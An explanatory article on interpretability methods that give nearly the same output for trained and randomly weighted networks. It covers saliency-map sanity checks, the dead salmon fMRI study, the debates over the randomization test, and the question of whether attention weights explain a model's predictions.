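# Explanation methods that are insensitive to the model they explain

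## What it means for an explanation to ignore the model

Explanation methods are procedures for finding out what a neural network does and why. A network's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that a program has adjusted on example data, so nobody can work out its reasoning by reading its code. The field that tries to recover this reasoning is called interpretability or explainable AI. Some of its methods highlight the parts of an image that mattered for a prediction. Others catalogue the concepts inside a language model or describe its internal state in English.

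Since 2018, researchers have found that several families of explanation methods produce almost the same result when the trained network is replaced with a random one or left out. Such an explanation cannot depend on anything the network learned, though it can still look convincing.

### Swapping the model and keeping the input

A typical network takes in an image or a sentence as a list of numbers and processes it in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer gives the output, such as a score for every label the image might have. The numbers a layer produces are its activations. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

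A network's weights start as random numbers (random initialization), and its outputs at that stage are worthless. Training then runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. Whatever the network has learned from the data is therefore in the weights, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Resetting the weights to new random values while keeping the number and arrangement of the layers (the architecture) gives a network of the same shape that has learned nothing. It still takes inputs, produces activations at every layer and gives answers, but the answers are meaningless.

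An explanation method is a function, E(model, input), that takes a model, and usually an input, and returns an account of what the model does. We can test whether E depends on the model by holding the input fixed, replacing the model with a very different one, and checking whether the explanation changes. When the replacement is a network with random weights, this is a randomization test, and the random network serves as a null model, a comparison system known to lack whatever the explanation is supposed to find.

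Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a very small model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which has two inputs and two weights. One common way to explain a prediction is to take the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. For this model, the gradient is (w₁, w₂). If the trained weights are (3, −1) and the input is (2, 5), the output is 1 and the gradient explanation is (3, −1). If we keep the same input but replace the weights with random ones, say (0.2, 4), the explanation becomes (0.2, 4), so it depends on the model.

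An edge detector is a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. If x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, a crude edge detector returns the difference between them, which is 3. The result is the same for the trained model, the random model, and no model at all, so it does not explain f. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that on real photographs, the output of an edge detector looks strikingly like that of some popular explanation methods.

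Some explanations depend only partly on the model. For instance, some methods multiply the gradient by the input, which in the example gives (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). This depends on the weights, but if x₂ is zero, the second entry is zero for any w₂. Similarly, if a picture has a black background, the background of the explanation stays blank under any weights, and the shape of the object shows through. The degree of sensitivity to the model can therefore depend on which feature of the explanation one compares.

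Passing the test proves little. A procedure that printed a scrambled code computed from all the weights would pass, because its output would change with any of them, but it would explain nothing. Failing the test doesn't quite prove that an explanation is false, either. Adebayo and colleagues allow that an explanation which survives randomization may still carry information about the architecture, which the original and randomized networks share. But such an explanation can't help someone find a fault in what the network learned, which is usually why people wanted it.

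### Three failures that are easy to confuse

An explanation fails most plainly when it is insensitive to the model, meaning that it hardly changes when a very different model replaces the original. Imagine a hospital whose software is meant to mark the regions of a chest X-ray that led a network to report pneumonia. An engineer loads an untrained network by mistake, and the marked regions still follow the ribs and the edge of the heart, so a doctor who studies them learns about the X-ray rather than the network.

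A score for explanations can be insensitive to the model even when the explanations themselves are not. Many methods produce thousands of explanations, too many to inspect, so researchers grade them with a number. For example, a method might write a short description of every unit in a language model, and a grading program might use each description to predict when the unit will be active. The average grade might be 0.80 on the trained model and 0.79 on a copy with random weights, even if the descriptions have nothing in common, such as "sarcastic remarks" in one case and "the word *the*" in the other. Since the grade is nearly the same for both models, a high grade is no evidence that the method found something the model had learned. This also applies if the grade barely changes when researchers randomize or remove the learned part of the explanation method itself.

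The third failure, a non-unique explanation, can arise even when everything responds to the model as it should. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a minimal example. A tiny system receives an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. With B stuck at 0, A alone still gives the right output every time, and B does the same with A stuck at 0. "A does it", "B does it" and "A and B both do it" therefore all fit the behaviour perfectly. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter, because A and B are interchangeable. But forcing A to 1 while X is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the account on which only B matters. Forcing B to 1 rules out the account on which only A matters in the same way, leaving only the account with both parts. It is clear which experiment to run in a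 system this small, but finding the experiments that would separate the candidate explanations in a large network is an unsolved problem.

Running these together leads to bad inferences in both directions. The little system with A and B would sail through a randomization test: rewire it so that the output depends on neither part, and all three explanations fail. A researcher who took the clean result as proof that "A does it" would still have picked one of three equally good answers arbitrarily. Meanwhile someone who hears that a method "works just as well on random networks" may conclude that its explanations are worthless, when the experiment compared only their scores. The repairs differ as well. An insensitive score calls for a better score, or at least for reporting how far the trained model exceeds the null model; it gives no reason by itself to throw away the explanations. Non-uniqueness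 calls for more discriminating experiments or a narrower set of admissible explanations, and no choice of null model will cure it. (The paper treats non-uniqueness as the deepest of the field's statistical troubles.)

### Why looking at the explanation does not settle it

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing people find it, with its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. They give the example of a text generator that is trained on reasons people wrote and then used to explain another model's decisions. Its explanations will read well, but nothing guarantees that they match the other model's computation. They worry that a judge could see a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, read the explanation next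 to it, and take that explanation for the actual basis of the forecast.

Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give a wrong answer with an explanation that faithfully reflects the reasoning behind it. Such an explanation may look bad but still be what an engineer needs.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because checking it would require knowing the model's reasoning, and a person who knew that wouldn't need the explanation. People can, however, compare the explanation with their own idea of how the task should be done. A map that highlights a dog's head looks right because people recognise dogs by their heads. A map of the image's edges can easily look right too, since most of the edges in a picture of a dog are where the dog is.

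People without training in explanation methods can find an explanation reasonable even when it ignores the model. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomized trial in which 1,058 people guessed the ages of faces in photographs. Most groups saw a neural network's guess, and some of them also saw a map of the pixels that supposedly mattered. One group's maps came from the network that made the guess, while another group saw random blobs around the border of the picture, away from the face. Asked how understandable and reasonable the explanations seemed, people gave the real maps 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71. People's guesses were off by an average of 8.0 years with the real maps, 8.7 with the random ones, and 8.4 when they saw the network's guess without a map. None of these differences in error was statistically significant. The random maps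 also didn't significantly reduce trust, measured by how close people's guesses stayed to the network's, although the data don't rule out guesses moving up to about a year and a half further away. One participant noticed that the network did badly at finding the face, but said "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

Verbal explanations raise the same difficulty. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security benefits. One group read explanations with content (this person will live long, so a later claim brings larger monthly payments). Another read empty ones, along the lines of "filing at 70 produces the most benefits". Both groups were equally satisfied with the software agent that gave the explanations. On a later test without help, the first group missed the best age by 2.5 years on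 average and the second by about 3. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the study tests how well satisfaction tracks content, not whether explanations are faithful to a model. Explanations written by a language model can do harm. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the AI was right half the time, and people who saw its reasoning or its after-the-fact explanations accepted more of its answers. People wrongly accepted answers especially often when the explanations gave only an answer's merits, and least often when they gave both merits and demerits.

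Measuring how well people perform, rather than how they feel, would have exposed the empty explanations in the Social Security study, but it still wouldn't measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg show why with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and they do better at their task, even though every highlight is false as an account of what the model used.

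The check therefore has to involve the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls this requirement independence, meaning that the check must be able to refute the explanation. The randomization test meets this requirement, but only for one narrow question. No test is complete because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to rely on proxies, whose results can vary from task to task. Jacovi and Goldberg would stop asking whether an explanation is faithful, yes or no. An explanation simpler than the model must lose something, so they ask for measures of how faithful it is, and for which inputs.

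### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration of a method finding something that cannot be there comes from brain research. In 2005 Craig Bennett, then working on scanning protocols at Dartmouth College, put a dead Atlantic salmon in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. According to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, his group had already scanned a pumpkin and a dead bird. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and instructed it to decide what emotion each person was feeling. Three years later Bennett needed an example for a talk on false positives, so he ran the old data through his usual software.

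*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, a 2009 conference poster by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, reported the results of scanning a dead salmon while showing it photographs. The software divides the scanned volume into small cubes, or voxels, and tests whether each one's signal differed between photographs and rest. Out of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed at a threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

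A threshold of 0.001 means that a voxel with no real response will pass about once in a thousand tries. That is strict for one test, but over 8,064 tests about eight voxels will pass by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be above 99.9 percent. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, and standard corrections exist for it. Some limit the chance of even one false positive across all the tests, and others limit the expected share of false positives among the findings. Bennett and colleagues tried one of each. No voxel passed either correction, even when they relaxed the limit from the usual 5 percent to 25 percent.

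Many researchers at the time skipped the correction and relied on a strict threshold plus a rule that active voxels had to form a cluster. But neighbouring voxels have similar signals, partly because the software smooths the image, so noise forms clusters too. In a quote on a Stanford Law School blog, Bennett says he was surprised by the position of the false positives, not by their presence. They formed a group along the midline of the fish's brain, just where a real finding might be. When Bennett, Baird and colleagues published the full article in 2010, under the same title, they reported that 193 of 260 brain-imaging studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used a correction, as had 9 of 42 posters at one conference session. The work won an Ig Nobel prize in 2012. By then, according to the authors' figures in Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, the share of published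 studies without correction had fallen from between 25 and 40 percent to 10 percent, though it is unclear how much the fish study contributed to the fall.

Interpretability researchers cite the salmon study because of its design. Bennett ran a complete analysis on a subject that certainly lacked what he was looking for, and got a positive result anyway. A network with random weights can serve as the same kind of subject. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term in this sense and closely imitates the study by running BERT, a language model from Google, on 300 sentences from film reviews with all its weights randomized. Some of its activations correlate "significantly" with whether a review is positive. This case is easy to handle because the usual correction would remove correlations this weak.

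Unlike the salmon's brain, which contained no information about the photographs, a random network contains information about its input, because its activations are computed from that input. Random weights don't necessarily destroy this information, so a classifier that predicts a review's sentiment from random activations may be using a real pattern in the words. Correcting for multiple comparisons won't remove such a result, because it isn't due to chance. The researcher has to run the same analysis on a random network and see how much of the result remains.

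## Saliency maps that look the same after the weights are randomized

A saliency map is meant to mark the parts of an input that mattered for a network's prediction. For an image, the map gives every pixel a number, shown as brightness or colour. Adebayo and colleagues ran the randomization test on several popular kinds of saliency map in 2018, and some of the maps barely changed when random weights replaced the trained ones. Other researchers questioned the test, and the argument went on for years. Both the result and the objections depend on how the software computes the maps.

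### How saliency maps work

Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and let f(x) be the score that a network gives it for one label, such as "dog". The simplest saliency map is the gradient:

E(x) = ∂f/∂x

Saliency maps are meant to show where in the image the evidence for the label lies, but they tend to be so noisy that people struggle to read them.

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the image, entry by entry:

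E(x) = x ⊙ ∂f/∂x

This turns a rate of change into a rough estimate of how much each pixel contributed to the score, and the maps look less diffuse. Both methods can still miss an important input. Suppose a network has a single input and its score is f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 3 the gradient is 0, so both maps are 0, even though the input is the only reason the score isn't 0. Researchers call this saturation.

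Integrated gradients deals with saturation by using the gradient at many points. The method starts from a baseline image x̄, usually all black, which stands for missing information, and fades the real image in:

E(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The integral is the average gradient along the path. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the map is 3 × 1/3 = 1, the whole score. In general, the map's values add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's.

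Guided backpropagation changes the way the software computes the gradient. Many networks contain ReLUs, simple functions that leave positive numbers alone and turn negative ones into 0. To get a gradient, the software starts at the output and carries a signal R back through the layers. At each ReLU it normally keeps R if the unit was active when the network processed the image, and otherwise sets it to 0. Guided backpropagation also sets R to 0 if it is negative:

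R′ = R · 1[unit active] · 1[R > 0]

Here 1[…] is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. As *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains, negative signals lower the activity of the unit under study, so blocking them should leave a clearer picture of whatever raises it. The pictures are much sharper. An older method, DeconvNet, checks only whether R is positive, not whether the unit was active.

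GradCAM works with regions instead of single pixels. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter k produces a grid of activations Aᵏ that records where its pattern occurs. GradCAM takes the grids from the last such layer, averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight, and adds up the weighted grids:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

E(x) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

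Z is the number of positions in a grid. The result is a coarse map of the regions that raise the score. Guided GradCAM multiplies this map by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail.

SmoothGrad can sit on top of any of these methods. It adds random noise gᵢ to N copies of the image, computes a map for each, and takes the average, so that much of the noise in the maps cancels out:

E_smooth(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ E(x + gᵢ)

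### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they randomized one layer after another from the output to the input, recomputing the maps each time, until none of the network's learned weights remained. In the independent version, they randomized a single layer and left the others trained. They drew the new weights from a narrow bell curve around zero, and got the same results with a uniform distribution.

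The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Its cascade took 17 steps. The others were a small convolutional network and a small multilayer perceptron, which connects every unit to all the units in the previous layer. Adebayo and colleagues trained both of these smaller networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format.

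"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the maps using four measures. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, which rank the pixels of each map by importance and measure how well the two rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. One uses signed values, which separate the pixels that count for the label from those that count against it, and the other uses absolute values, which keep only the strength. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the two maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. As a baseline, the paper also compares real maps with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

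Gradient maps changed when the weights did. So did GradCAM maps, and Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM showed no change on any network or dataset, however many layers had lost their trained weights. In a further example, an Inception v4 network had learned to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided backpropagation maps with trained and with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable. (The verdict on GradCAM depends somewhat on the measure: on Inception v3, its SSIM was about as high as that of the two methods that failed.)

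For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values it stayed high, and the bird in the photograph was still visible in the maps after many of the network's blocks had been randomized. Someone relying on the pictures could easily have mistaken a map from a badly damaged network for one from the intact network. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) therefore counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

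The second test randomizes the data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7, and trained networks until they reproduced more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. A network can only do this by memorizing, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared the saliency maps from these networks with those from a network trained on the true labels. A method that produces the same maps for both can't be explaining how the images relate to their labels, such as how CT scans relate to diagnoses.

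Gradient maps changed a great deal in this test, with or without SmoothGrad, and the GradCAM maps broke up into more disconnected pieces. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive importance to most of the digit. Many signs flipped in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, but the digit remained easy to see. An analyst looking only at the pictures might well have accepted them as explanations of a working classifier.

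### Why the shape of the input survives

Gradient times input is 0 wherever the input is 0, and rescaling the map for display can hide the remaining differences. In the linear model with two weights, if the input is x = (0, 5), weights of (1, 2) give the map (0, 10) and weights of (−3, 0.5) give (0, 2.5). Software usually rescales a map so that its largest value is 1 before displaying it. Both maps then become (0, 1), even though the gradients were very different.

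Signs can preserve part of the difference. With weights of (4, −2), the map is (0, −10), which rescales to (0, −1) and points the opposite way. But if the software takes absolute values, the map is (0, 1) again. The rank correlation with signs can therefore fall to zero while the picture looks the same. Integrated gradients has the same weakness because it multiplies by x − x̄, which equals x when the baseline is black.

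The effect grows with the share of the image that is black. Adebayo and colleagues tested this without a network by multiplying images by random vectors instead of gradients. The structure of the image dominated the product, especially in images with many zeros. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that the multiplication carries the input's patterns into the map regardless of the network's parameters. They ran the checks on text too, where the conclusions from images did not directly apply.

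Guided backpropagation contains no such multiplication, so its failure needs another explanation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked one out for a network with one layer of random filters, a ReLU and a random output layer. Consider a single patch y of the image. Filter wᵢ is active if its product with the patch, wᵢ · y, is positive. Each active filter then adds a copy of itself to the map at that spot, multiplied by a number that depends on its output weight vᵢ:

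Σᵢ h(vᵢ) wᵢ · 1[wᵢ · y > 0]

For the plain gradient, h(v) is simply v. For guided backpropagation, h(v) is v if v is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the patch has two pixels, y = (1, 0), and there are three filters, (1, 2), (1, −2) and (3, 1), with output weights 1, 1 and −1. All three are active. The plain gradient is (1, 2) + (1, −2) − (3, 1) = (−1, −1), which doesn't resemble the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the filter with the negative weight and returns (1, 2) + (1, −2) = (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness.

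The second entries cancel exactly with these numbers, and on average with random filters. Every active filter points at least slightly in the direction of the patch, while its other components are equally likely to be positive or negative, so the sum of many active filters points along the patch. Nie and colleagues prove that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever label is being explained. The plain gradient gives random noise because positive and negative output weights are equally common, so the copies of the patch cancel too.

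The number of filters needed to recover the image depends on the size of the patch. For filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. In an experiment with a photograph of a tabby cat, 256 larger filters already produced a recognizable picture. In a network without local filters, the patch is the whole image, and even 70,000 hidden units could not match the picture from a convolutional network with 64 filters. DeconvNet also recovers the image, but only if the network has max-pooling layers, which keep the largest activation in each small neighbourhood.

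Guided backpropagation recovers the input image only partially when the network is trained. First-layer filters typically respond to edges, so smooth patches drop out of the map, and later layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues saw this effect of training in the image classifier VGG-16, where the map from the random network reproduced every fine detail of the photograph but the map from the trained network kept only some of it. Adebayo and colleagues' description of "no change" is therefore a little too strong for VGG-16.

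The guided backpropagation map does not reflect the network's decision. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into the convolutional layers of VGG-16 but left the final layers, which turn features into labels, random. The guided backpropagation map was almost the same as for the fully trained network. Over 10,000 images, switching to another label changed the guided backpropagation maps much less than the gradient maps. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. This changed the gradient map considerably but hardly changed the guided backpropagation map.

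The architecture can make even a plain gradient map look like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends on the filter and on which of the nine units around the pixel are active. In a uniform region, the pattern of active units is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even though the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that something similar may happen in networks with many such layers.

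### Disputes over the test

The earliest objection predates the main paper and concerns a workshop version of it, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The workshop version made the broader claim that random and trained networks produce similar explanations, judged by eye and by rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped invent integrated gradients, defended the method in a reply with the same title preceded by *A Note About*. They traced the result to two choices in the analysis.

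One cause of the high correlation was the use of absolute values. Keeping the signs reduced the correlation between the maps of a trained and a randomized digit classifier to 0. The other cause was including black pixels, which make up nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives each of them exactly 0 for any network. Two lists of positive numbers that are otherwise random but share zeros in half their positions already have a rank correlation above 0.8, so the high correlation was little evidence about the method. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels and kept the absolute values, the correlation dropped sharply and levelled off around 0.4. They could also explain this remaining correlation, because multiplying an image by two unrelated random vectors gives an average correlation of 0.424.

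Adebayo and colleagues addressed these points in the main paper, which reports correlations with and without signs and shows maps with separate colours for positive and negative values. By then the two sides largely agreed on the numbers. Integrated gradients does depend on the weights, but the usual display hides much of this. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledge that they have not shown the method to be trustworthy, and that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers. The original criticism still applies for people who look at unsigned pictures.

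Another response was to change the method. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) starts from gradient times input and makes the labels compete for each pixel. This keeps a pixel from appearing in every label's map merely because it is bright, and the modified maps pass the sanity checks.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounds the test. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background. The correct map for a trained network presumably highlights the digit, and a random network may highlight it too, since there is nothing else to highlight. Similar maps would then reflect the simplicity of the task and say nothing against the method. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, may have the same problem. Yona and Greenfeld propose to average the difference between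 the trained and the random network's maps over several tasks t that could have produced the image:

Σₜ P(t | x) · [E(Mₜ, x) − E(M′, x)]

The original test compares saliency maps from a network trained on a single task with maps from a network whose weights are random. For guided backpropagation, the difference between the two sets of maps may be close to zero.

The next experiments used tasks for which the right map was known. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and one network learned to classify the digit while another learned to identify the added shape. A third task used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed every time, highlighting the relevant object for the trained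 network and both objects for the random one.

This rules out the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores training. It is also compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues, in which trained filters determine which patches get through. If the baboon never affects any label, a network can learn to discard it early on. But Nie and colleagues found that the method was worst at distinguishing the evidence for different labels within one network, and the experiments with pairs and shapes don't test that. Yona and Greenfeld still hold that an explanation should depend on the model, but they conclude that a careful version of the test may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

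Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the use of the test for ranking methods. Several of them had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the score back through the network in shares and tends to do badly on the test. Their simplest argument concerns noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

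where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, σ_AB is 0 and the factor is close to 0 as well. A program that ignores the network and prints fresh random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps in deep ReLU networks behave a lot like noise, which gives them an advantage over cleaner maps.

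They also argue that randomizing from the top leaves too much of the network intact. While the lower layers keep their trained weights, any part of the image they don't respond to stays irrelevant, whatever the layers above do. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of activations is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and both feed into a unit with random weights, the weaker group has about a 3 percent chance of contributing more, according to a formula in the 2022 preprint of Binder and colleagues. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When the researchers randomized single layers in ResNet-34, the scores for its 1,000 labels remained strongly correlated with the original ones. If the network's output has hardly changed, a faithful map shouldn't change much either.

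These arguments weaken any conclusion drawn from the early steps of a cascade. They are less effective as a defense of guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even after every layer was randomized. Moreover, the theory of Nie and colleagues applies directly to fully random networks.

Binder and colleagues also have evidence in favour of guided backpropagation. They took the regions that each map rated highest, replaced them one by one with blurred copies, and recorded how quickly the score for the label fell. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This result counts against discarding a method because it failed the randomization test. However, blurring destroys edges, so a map of an object's edges might do well in this experiment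 without depending on the network at all. The comparison did not include an edge detector, so it can't rule this out. Binder and colleagues also note that blurred images are somewhat implausible inputs and that other ways of altering them would give other results.

Binder and colleagues also raise the more general doubt that a network with random weights is unlike any that people would use, so it is unclear what practical quality the test measures. This objection seems right when the test is used to rank good methods, but a null model doesn't have to be realistic. If an engineer can't tell from a map whether the network has been trained, the map is unlikely to reveal a subtler fault. Binder and colleagues accept the underlying principle and recommend using the test only to establish whether randomization has an effect.

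Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their first variant randomizes the layers from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that noisy maps give a method less of an advantage. This made gradient maps considerably more similar before and after randomization but barely affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise had inflated the differences between methods, as Binder and colleagues suspected, but about nine tenths of the gap remained.

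The second variant drops similarity measures and compares the disorder of the maps. It sorts the values in a map into bins, computes the entropy H of the resulting histogram, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins, and reports the relative rise after all the weights have become random:

(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

A method that outputs pure noise and a fixed edge detector would both score about 0, because their maps are equally disordered before and after the weights are randomized. The score relies on an extra assumption, that a good method produces more disordered maps for a random network. A map could change completely and still score 0 if its values kept the same spread.

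Most of the critics agree with Adebayo and colleagues about what a failure means, provided that the comparison uses signed values, fully random weights and images with more than one thing to highlight. A pass still proves little. The plain gradient, for example, passes because a random network's gradient is noise, which doesn't show whether a trained network's gradient marks the right pixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the test as a minimum that even naive methods should meet, and notes that SmoothGrad passes although its maps for a randomized network still resemble the output of a noisy edge detector. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise holds that a method can pass both of the original tests and still be useless for the task at hand.

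### Later networks

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* that results for one network may not hold for another. They tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. The label and the position of the box have separate maps. The researchers scored by eye how much the maps changed under random weights. All four methods got 7 points on EfficientDet-D0, the newest detector, and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients got 5 and guided backpropagation only 1, because its maps showed a checkerboard pattern that persisted after randomization.

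Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are identical on it, and guided backpropagation's good score there doesn't vindicate the method. The same applies to other networks without ReLUs, including most vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them to one another. The study used only 15 images for this test, and its verdicts on the two older detectors are inconsistent. In the discussion, every method passes on all three detectors, but in the conclusion, they pass only on EfficientDet-D0. When Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a version of SSD on sonar images of marine debris with random labels and noisy boxes, every method's maps differed from those of the properly trained version, though for some objects they differed mainly in intensity and texture.

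Some recent work builds the explanation into the network and then applies the randomization test to it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does this for HiT, a vision transformer designed so that users can see how each patch affects the label. When its developers randomized the layers from the output downwards, as in the original cascade, the maps changed markedly. They measured the change with absolute rank correlation and absolute Pearson correlation, both of which would also fall if the randomized network's maps were pure noise. The result shows that HiT's maps are not edge detection, but it doesn't show how accurately they describe what the trained network does.

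## Attention weights that can be changed without changing the prediction

Many networks that process text give every word an attention weight while making a prediction. These weights look like an explanation, and unlike a saliency map, they require no extra computation after the prediction. Anyone can colour the words by weight and treat the heat map as showing which words mattered. In 2019, researchers found that very different weights often lead to the same prediction, and a dispute followed over what this implies.

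### From weights to heat maps

In the models at the centre of the dispute, an encoder turns the T words of a text into T vectors h₁, …, h_T, called hidden states. The attention component computes a score sₜ for each hidden state and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The model then takes the weighted average of the hidden states and computes its output from that average:

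c = Σₜ αₜhₜ

ŷ = σ(θ · c)

Here θ is a list of learned output weights, and the function σ turns the result into a probability. A hidden state with a weight of 0.9 dominates the average, and one with a weight near 0 barely affects it. So when the model calls a review negative, the word with the largest weight seems to be the reason.

But a large weight makes no difference if the other hidden states would have led to the same output. Suppose a text has two words with hidden states (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the output weights are (2, 0), and we leave out σ. Attention weights of 0.95 and 0.05 give the average (1, 0.09) and an output of 2. If we swap the attention weights, a heat map highlights the second word instead of the first, but the average is (1, −0.09) and the output is still 2. Any other attention weights also give 2, because the first entry of the average is always 1 and the second is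 multiplied by 0.

Hidden states can easily become this similar when the encoder mixes information between words. The BiLSTM, a common encoder at the time, processes a text in both directions and carries a memory from word to word, so the hidden state at "the" may contain information about the whole sentence.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained BiLSTM models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

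They compared the attention weights with the gradient of the output with respect to each word, and with the change in the output when that word was left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation like Spearman's. They also tested a much simpler encoder, which computes each hidden state from one word alone. The table shows the average τ between attention and each measure, with a range where the average differs between classes.

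| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| CNN (question answering) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

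Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and the arbitrary ranking of these words could lower τ by itself. Jain and Wallace doubt that this explains the result, because the same noise should also affect the simple encoder, where agreement was much higher. Gradients and leave-one-out scores also agreed better with each other than either did with attention, except on SNLI. Jain and Wallace concede that attention might still agree with the other measures on the few most important words.

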